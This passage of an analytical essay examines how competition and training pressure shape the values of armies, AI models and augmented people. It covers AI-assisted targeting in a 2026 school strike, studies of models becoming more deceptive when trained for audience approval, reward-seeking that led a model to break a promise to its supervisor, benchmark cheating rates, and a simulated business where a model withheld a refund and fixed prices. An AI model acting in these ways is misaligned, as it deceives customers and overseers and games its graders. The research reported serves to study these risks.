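Competition over speed explains this poorly, because Hamas had no comparable targeting system to keep up with. Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued the same day let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Commanders therefore lowered their standards deliberately and almost at once, out of fear, anger or a belief that the emergency required it. The software let them apply the lower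 standard on a much larger scale.

### What is known about the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. We cannot tell from the rate of strikes how long officers spent on each target, since they could have checked much of the list before the war began.

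That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that it had separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth by 2017.

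President Trump at first blamed Iran, although footage showed a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission considered the out-of-date targeting database worse than ordinary carelessness. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

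The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held it since. In October, Bloomberg reported that aides to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect nothing before the elections of 3 November.

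Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. According to Raw Story's *Hegseth 'set the stage' for killing 123 kids* (2026), they told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials also blamed outdated intelligence and an overreliance on AI.

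According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a hostile newsletter that draws on the same Bloomberg investigation, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

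Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. But after the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

Iran has accused the United States of using Anthropic's model Claude as well as Maven, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, also insisted that humans had approved it, according to the summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon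 Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. If the unnamed officials are right, the people who approved the strike were approving an old mistake and had not been given time to find it.

### Why the school stayed on the list

Bad records can lead to deadly strikes even when no AI is involved. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". The main database's entry for the Minab site had been out of date for about a decade, including years when there was no war with Iran and no time pressure.

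Haste explains why nobody caught the error in February, but the United States chose the day the war began. In a surprise attack, there is good reason to hit many targets at once, especially people and missile launchers that could move, but much less reason to hit an unverified building in the first hours. The crew of the USS Vincennes had a better excuse in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed sailors, who were within range of enemy aircraft and believed they were under attack.

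The cuts to civilian protection were also a choice, and rivalry is a weak explanation for them because the teams cost so little. If an analyst costs $200,000 a year, the ten who once worked at Central Command together cost about as much each year as one Tomahawk missile. An army under severe competitive pressure would have many larger savings to make first. Bloomberg notes, however, that a review by the team might not have raised doubts about the school.

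Rivalry probably influenced judgement earlier and less directly, by shaping what commanders thought would win. In January Hegseth promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. In March Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. This looks like Dafoe's vicarious selection, which has the weakness of depending on a guess about what will win. American forces hit 13,000 targets within a month. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

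If Feldstein is right, the armed forces gained little by giving up careful checking. The model of keepers and droppers assumes that those who drop a value gain an advantage. But in war, where tests are rare and hard to interpret, an army can drop a value because its leaders wrongly believe it keeps them from winning. Competition would correct this mistake slowly, if at all.

Targets can be checked more carefully without much delay. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. This would take seconds and might well have caught a school with a visible playground. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not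 get them. His account supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding, in which the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. It also suggests that what happened at Minab had more to do with militaries not asking for such checks than with competition preventing them.

### What holds armies back

Law, policy and self-interest restrain armies, as do any limits that AI developers write into their contracts. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows that the attackers failed to do so. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so AI could raise or lower the standard. Software that checks a building in seconds makes more verification feasible, but a commander who approves hundreds of strikes a day may claim to have had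 no time for it.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop or set a minimum time for review. It also exempts some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, from the special approval that other autonomous weapons need. A person who chooses coordinates from an AI-assisted list, approves them within seconds and sends a Tomahawk has not used an autonomous weapon, so the policy would have done little to protect the pupils in Minab.

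Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no rule required a pause, an independent audit or a public account after harm to civilians as grave as that at the school. American share markets, by contrast, halt trading automatically when prices fall 7 per cent. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and in March, weeks after the school was hit, the Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record".

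States have made firmer statements about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of any decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep that control, a modest example of two rivals protecting the same value. They gave up little military advantage by doing so, because submarines hidden at sea can survive a first strike, and a state that has them can retaliate without launching within minutes. The statements are hard to verify, though, and they do not rule out AI in the warning systems a president would rely on. A leader with ten minutes to judge an AI's warning of attack would have the same difficulty as an officer with 20 seconds to judge a name.

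Armies also have selfish reasons to be careful. A missile that hits a school instead of the naval base fails to destroy its target, and killing children helps the enemy to recruit and to win sympathy abroad. Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) measured part of this effect in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. In Afghanistan, a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, so the harm that carelessness does to an army varies from war to war. That harm also comes late. Commanders who count strikes every day will see the benefit of hurrying at once, but may never connect an ambush the following month with the check that an officer skipped.

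## What training to win does to AI models, and what delegating does to people

If a commander measures success by the number of strikes, units will carry out more strikes and may neglect checks that aren't measured. AI training has a similar weakness. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in building a language model, the model produces many answers, a process called a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anything the score leaves out can change as a side effect. A firm that trains its AI to win customers could therefore change the hybrid's values unintentionally.

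### A pitch that wins 55 times in 100

Suppose a shop uses a model to write sales pitches, and 2 per cent of them exaggerate. When customers compare an exaggerated pitch with an honest one, they choose the exaggerated one 55 per cent of the time. For each product, the model writes two pitches, customers pick one, and the shop trains the model to write more like the winners.

If a share *p* of pitches exaggerate, the share among the winners is *p*² + 0.55 × 2*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 0.1*p*(1 − *p*). The first round raises exaggeration from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. If the model copies the winners' mix exactly each time, half its pitches exaggerate after about 40 rounds. By then it exaggerates 25 times as often as its original version, but its gain in sales is small, since it beats that version in only 52.4 per cent of comparisons.

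A fairly weak check could prevent this. If an inspector catches one exaggerated pitch in ten and gives the sale to the honest one, exaggeration's win rate falls from 55 to 49.5 per cent, and it dies out. But the inspector will catch some kinds of exaggeration less often than others, and training will favour any kind that still wins more than half its contests.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation, which Harré applied to firms, also describes this process. If a trait is visible in the model's answers, its average level changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. In the shop's first round, that covariance is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.2 percentage points. A trait spreads if it tends to appear in answers that score well, even if it isn't the reason they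 score well, but it can't spread if no answer displays it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The grader rewarded only correct answers. They measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model during training, and the equation closely tracked the changes. A developer could use the same method to watch for unwanted traits during training.

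### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real American candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

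Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. Each character gave an opinion of both and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In the other method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' opinions.

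The trained models usually beat their original versions, but not by much. The largest gain was on social media, where Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5 per cent of contests. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new messages of each kind for bad conduct. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Conduct flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
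|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, and the simpler training method produced the same pattern. The most striking figure in the paper is a 188.6 per cent rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation there fell by 29 per cent, even though its posts became more popular.

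The summary lists a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

The definitions were also broad. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. One post about a bombing said that 80 people had died, but the article said at least 78. That error is much less serious than most people would imagine from the word "disinformation".

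To check the sales result with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches by Llama, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the result with simulated customers. The training therefore made pitches more persuasive to real people, but not necessarily because of the false claims, since most of the pitches contained none.

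When the researchers replaced the characters with simple demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city, the harm was less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

### Competition or approval?

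The experiment involved less competition than its name suggests. During training, each model's messages competed only against other messages from the same model, and no rival firm changed its pitches in response. Developers use almost the same procedure to make ordinary chatbots more pleasant, by training them on whichever of two answers people prefer. The researchers did not train a comparison model that learned from the same audience without a contest, for example from separate ratings of each message, so they could not isolate the effect of competition. The results are better evidence about training for approval than about competition, which matters mainly because it gives firms a reason to train models this way.

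The simulated customers also could not check the facts. They saw two pitches but not the product's real description, so they had no way to tell which pitch was honest. Boeing's customers were in much the same position with the 737 MAX. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who have other sources of information, might punish invented claims. If the simulated customers had returned faulty goods and remembered the seller, the models could well have learned to be more accurate.

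Suppliers can also refuse to help. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks. A campaign that wanted such a model could have trained Qwen or Llama instead, as the researchers did, in an hour or two on a single graphics chip.

The two models in the main experiment are small and now old. Evidence from larger models comes mostly from research on how reinforcement learning changes what a model pursues. That research involves graders rather than customers.

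### Learning to please the grader

A model might behave well because it is pursuing what its developer intended, or because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If a programming model decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking, and its work looks exactly like honest work.

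In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two dispositions. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader wanted one thing and the company's leaders wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what its own documents said the grader wanted, the model is following the grader.

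They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
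|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. In 14 coding tests that measured only harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the versions also sided with the grader more as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between users, leaders and the law changed much less.

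A model that is honest only when it predicts that honesty will score well resembles the calculating AIs that Millidge describes. The bank's AI voice agent could develop the same weakness. If reviewers score its calls on whether it acknowledged the applicant's objections, the agent may learn to acknowledge them warmly without recording them. The reviewed calls would look excellent, and reviewing more calls the same way would not reveal the problem.

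OpenAI's released models go through safety training, so these results do not describe the models customers use. They may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes a similar prediction from a more general theory of why traits spread in training. Firms want AI that can do many kinds of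 work, so if the prediction is right, commercial demand pushes developers towards training that makes reward-seeking more likely.

### Training for better conduct

Training can also select for good conduct if the grader rewards it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. They then trained a model to behave harmfully, and its conduct deteriorated less than that of a model without any reinforcement learning. The gap was 0.26 points on broad tests of alignment but only 0.07 on tests about health, which were closer to the harmful training. The researchers caution that any long course of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

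Such persistence would be valuable in a hybrid. If a firm rented a truthful model and trained it on the firm's own sales figures, as the shop did, the model might keep more of its honesty. It would presumably still lose some if exaggeration kept winning sales.

Safety scores may not help a firm pick such a model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared seven safety benchmarks with how much harmful behaviour models later learned in three training environments. Most of the benchmarks predicted it poorly. The best, a test of whether a model flatters its user by agreeing, had a correlation of −0.87 with later harm in one environment, −0.57 in another and a statistically insignificant +0.31 in the third. The training environment therefore matters as well as the starting model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory.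 When AI agents are copied according to how they behave, the compromises between goals that survive are the ones their environment rewards, whether or not those compromises are decent.

### Do the best models cheat more?

Tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest that the most capable AI models don't tend to cheat the most. We would expect them to if honesty held models back. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

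| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 per cent |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 per cent |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 per cent |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 per cent |

The two models at the top of this table are among the strongest available. A bank that rents one of them gets a low cheating rate without giving up capability, so this kind of honesty may not put it at a disadvantage. The difference between Google's two models suggests that a developer can change its models' cheating rate a great deal while competing as hard as ever.

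The figures do not prove that honesty and capability go together. A stronger model may cheat less only because it can solve more tasks honestly, and it might still cheat on tasks that are too hard for it. It may also be better at recognising a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified that the researchers were setting the grader against the user, and sided with the user for that reason.

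Results also vary between tests. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in 2026, METR detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Either OpenAI greatly improved its models' conduct within months, or the two tests measure different things.

### Running a business to win

Gray Swan's agents had tasks to finish, whereas the testing company Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any model previously tested. The model had also told a customer that a refund was coming but had not paid it. In a version with several competing machines, it agreed with its rivals to fix prices.

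The model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which more or less openly invited this sort of thing. Andon Labs tested the model without further training, so it already had these tactics and did not learn dishonesty from the simulated market. How much they contributed to its success is less clear. Fixing prices could be worth a lot, but an unpaid refund saves only a few dollars in a business that earns thousands.

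A business simulation shows how much one competitor gains from bad conduct, but not what happens if everyone behaves that way. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who worked in three shared factories and had to consume about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents could give each other resources or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time. When they removed benevolence, the population quickly collapsed, and the damage rose sharply once about a quarter of the agents lacked it. When they made all the agents value power more, the population stayed low.

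The agents' community needed benevolence, but competition might not have preserved it. The experiment did not test this, because prompts fixed each agent's values. Unkind agents could outcompete kind ones even as the whole community fails, as happens with the saboteurs in Fresh Economic Thinking's four firms.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The person in a hybrid may also behave worse, even if the AI's dispositions never change. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, a standard test of honesty, people see the result of a die roll and earn more for reporting a higher number. An honest person reports 3.5 on average, so someone who always reports a six earns about 71 per cent more.

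About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. Among those who had to let a machine report for them, honesty depended on how they instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a three, and about 75 per cent of them were honest. Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, and a smaller share of them were honest. The last group set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and only 12 to 16 per cent of them chose complete honesty.

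Moving a slider towards profit lets people cheat without stating the lie, which they would have to do if they wrote a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a three. Yet in this task the machine can raise profits only by misreporting the roll. The results were similar when people could choose whether to delegate, so being forced to use the machine does not explain their dishonesty.

These experiments had no rivals, so they do not show that competition makes people delegate dishonestly. But competition does affect how people delegate, because writing detailed rules and keeping them up to date takes time, and a firm in a hurry will prefer to set a target. Suppose the bank's manager tells the voice agent to reduce the number of refusals that applicants dispute. The agent could explain the decisions better, or it could make objecting so tedious that people give up. The manager may never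 learn which it did, and may avoid finding out.

This is a problem for the strategy-stealing argument, because Christiano's broad instruction to make money is much closer to the slider than to the written rules. He assumes that the owner's values remain good while the AI competes, but Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that giving a broad instruction can tempt owners to accept conduct they would refuse to carry out themselves.

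### Who refuses

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people. But when the instructions called for as much cheating as possible in the die-roll task, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. The same gap appeared in a game about reporting income for tax.

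Replacing a loan officer with an AI can therefore remove a safeguard that isn't in the bank's rules, since some officers would have refused to mislead an applicant. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested are no longer current, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a model that refuses because it expects a grader to punish cheating may comply once a manager convinces it that nobody is grading.

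Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General appeals to ethics did little. The most effective warning forbade the specific kind of cheating and appeared next to the user's request, but even that usually left some cheating. A bank could write such a warning for its voice agent, for example by forbidding it to mark an objection as settled while the applicant still disputes the decision. But someone would have to foresee that trick first, and the loan officers who used to make the calls are best placed to do so.

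## Whether competition would change augmented people themselves

Training a model to win can change what it pursues, and a drug or an implant might do the same to a person. A loan officer who works alongside an AI can still compare the bank's new habits with their own sense of what applicants deserve, but augmentation could alter that sense directly. Suppose an officer takes a drug that makes screen work absorbing but also dulls the discomfort of hearing a refused applicant's distress. The officer handles more cases, which benefits the bank. If someone then asks the officer whether the change was good, the officer may sincerely see nothing wrong, because the drug has altered the sense they would use to judge it.

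Ordinary experiences, such as parenthood or twenty years of night shifts, also change people's values. Augmentation might change them faster, and employers could favour changes that raise output.

### Enhancements that cancel out

Some enhancements, such as resistance to a disease, are worth having even if everyone has them. Others help a person only if other people don't get them too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of height, which brings social advantages that would vanish if everyone grew by the same amount.

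Suppose two lawyers compete for a promotion worth 10 points to each. If neither takes a stimulant, each has an even chance and can expect 5 points. Taking the drug lowers the user's payoff by 2 points through lost sleep and missed evenings at home. It gives a lawyer a 90 per cent chance of promotion if the rival abstains, but the chances are even again if both take it. The first number in each cell is the first lawyer's expected payoff.

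| | Second lawyer abstains | Second lawyer takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer abstains | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| First lawyer takes the drug | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A lawyer who takes the drug gains 2 points whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with 3 points each instead of 5. Because the drug adds 40 percentage points to a lawyer's chances, it is worth taking only if the promotion is worth more than 5 points. People will therefore be tempted to accept worse side effects when the prize is bigger. If the drug also improved each user's work by 3 points, both would end up with 6, which is more than if neither took it.

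In the original case, both lawyers would welcome a ban. But suppose the drug also makes them stop minding the missed sleep and evenings. Each would then value the outcome at 5 points and have no reason to want a ban. Carlsmith's hope for ending negative-sum races depends on competitors wanting to end them, and an enhancement could remove that wish.

### Athletes, students, surgeons and pilots

Elite sport resembles the lawyers' contest because the number of medals is fixed. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. Each athlete answered either a question about doping or a harmless one about a birthday, depending on a date only they knew, so no answer could incriminate anyone. The study estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per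 cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Drug tests at the events caught 0.5 and 3.6 per cent. Petróczi and colleagues (2022) used a different method of indirect questioning at the same events and estimated about 21 and 11 per cent. The true figures are very uncertain, but even the lower estimates are well above what the tests found.

McCabe, Knight and colleagues (2005) surveyed 10,904 students at 119 American colleges. About 4 per cent had used prescription stimulants without a medical reason in the past year, but the rate ranged from zero to 25 per cent across colleges and was higher where admission was more competitive. Those colleges may also have had more students who could easily get the drugs.

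It isn't clear that such students gain much. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults either a placebo or one of three popular "smart drugs" before a set of hard puzzles. On the drugs, people put in more effort but chose their moves less well, and were no more likely to find the best solution. Even so, people may race to adopt such drugs if they believe their rivals gain an advantage from them.

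In a survey of about 1,100 surgeons in Germany, Franke and colleagues (2013) found that 8.9 per cent admitted having used prescription or illegal drugs to sharpen their thinking. Indirect questioning raised the estimate to 19.9 per cent. Surgeons who felt more pressure to perform were more likely to use such drugs.

Armed forces have supplied stimulants to their own troops. Germany sent its army and air force about 35 million methamphetamine tablets between April and July 1940. Emonson and Vanderbeek (1995) surveyed 464 American fighter pilots from the 1991 Gulf War and found that 57 per cent had used stimulants during the deployment. Use ranged from 3 per cent in some units to 96 per cent in others, and was higher in units that flew long patrols. Among users, 61 per cent called the drugs essential to the mission. A later air force consent form described taking them as voluntary, but let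 commanders ground a pilot who declined. The pilots took stimulants mostly to counter tiredness, so this is better evidence of pressure from an employer than of pressure to match Iraqi pilots.

### What the users wanted afterwards

For the most part, these people changed how they acted but kept the same aims. The athletes already wanted to win, the students already wanted good marks, and the pilots wanted to stay awake and get home.

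A well-known question tests whether competition makes people value winning above everything else. In the 1980s the physician Bob Goldman reported that about half of elite athletes would take a drug that guaranteed a gold medal but killed them within five years. When Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013) asked 212 track and field athletes about the same bargain, only two accepted it, but 25 said they would take the drug if it was illegal and had no consequences. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had followed the athletes from the start of their careers to see whether competition had changed them.

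In some cases the drugs did change people's aims directly. Some German soldiers became dependent on methamphetamine, which gave them a strong new desire for the drug. Steroids have a weaker effect. Chegeni and colleagues (2021) pooled 12 randomised trials in healthy men and found that steroids raised self-reported aggression by about 0.17 of a standard deviation.

Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate a chemical messenger in the brain. Of the patients taking these drugs, 17.1 per cent had an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Competition played no part, but a drug that people take for one purpose can evidently change what they pursue. If a drug with a side effect like this also helped people win promotions, competition would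 spread the side effect too, much as training an AI model can reinforce any trait that tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

### Brain implants in late 2026

Implants are much further than drugs from giving healthy people an advantage. One of the most advanced belongs to Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Electrodes pick up signals from the part of his brain that controls speech, and software turns them into words. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months and rated 79 per cent of some 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) gives his speed as 56 words per minute and reports that he works full time.

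That has transformed Harrell's life, but people usually converse at around 150 words a minute, so a healthy colleague would gain nothing from his implant. The device also does not change his judgement. He knows what he meant to say, compares it with the words on the screen, and can correct them.

Other devices have similar aims. In March, a Chinese system that helps people move their hands became the first invasive brain implant of this kind to win market approval (China Daily, *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod*, 2026). In September, the American company Paradromics announced that its first participant had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Elon Musk's Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November, it received permission for a pivotal trial, which could support an application to sell the device (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink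 Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Musk hopes eventually to merge humans with machines, but the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, uses his implant to move a cursor (Vance, *The Merge*).

Employers cannot yet favor workers whose implants make them think faster, so claims about how competition would change such workers rest on thought experiments and a loose comparison with drugs.

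### Minds that employers can copy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed of these thought experiments. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and feels as that person would. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make ems before they build other AI as capable as people, that copying an em is cheap, and that nobody knows how to redesign one much. He also assumes fairly weak regulation, then applies ordinary economics to this scenario.

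Because employers can copy workers freely, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Employers copy the most productive minds, so nearly all ems descend from perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Ems work for most of their waking hours, and many exist for only a few hours, to do a single task. Hanson thinks they would mostly find their lives worth living.

The speed of copying makes selection powerful. Suppose engineers scan 1,000 people, of whom ten love working 14-hour days. If employers quadruple the number of copies of those ten every month but only double the others, there are 163,840 eager workers after seven months and 126,720 of everyone else. Eager workers have gone from 1 per cent of the population to a majority, although nobody has become keener on work. In a survey, most of the ems would say they were content with long hours, because employers had made fewer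 copies of the people who would complain.

Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would come before capable AI now looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI models already do much of the work he expected emulations to do. An employer who needs workers quickly will copy a model, which requires no brain scan and has no memories of a family. The thought experiment is more useful for understanding how cheap copying changes a population than for predicting what will happen to augmented people.

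### A single evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests a different way people could change. A few times in the history of life, separate organisms have become parts of a larger one. Complex cells, for instance, arose when two kinds of microbe joined together. Humans and AI might become just as dependent on each other, so that selection would act on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the idea as speculative and says people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

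Selection could act on human-AI pairs as units only if they met Lewontin's three conditions. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes that passing on a pair's traits could be as simple as copying the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's devices. Selection would then favour whatever helped a pair leave more descendants. If the human following the AI's advice without arguing had this effect, that habit would spread, even if both the human and the AI disapproved of it.

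This would be slow. If each round in the model of keepers and droppers lasted one human generation of 25 years, a 2 per cent disadvantage would take more than 2,700 years to cut a value's share from 90 per cent to half.

Businesses could change much faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey points out that firms compete but do not normally have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit new people around it. Markets would then favour the firms that reproduced themselves most reliably. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people based on how well they follow the AI's routines. A bank built this way could open a hundred branches and hire only officers who were comfortable sending refusals without explanation, which would change the kind of person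 doing the job even if no officer had an implant.

Rainey adds that coming first would not guarantee that humans would be in charge. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Hochberg is less troubled, calling such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier mergers produced more complex and stable organisms. But stability is a poor measure of whether human values survive. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more a human-AI combination would need to count as one mind. If the combination did not meet that requirement, selection could still shape it as a whole, but no single mind would be able to judge the result.

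### Better judgement

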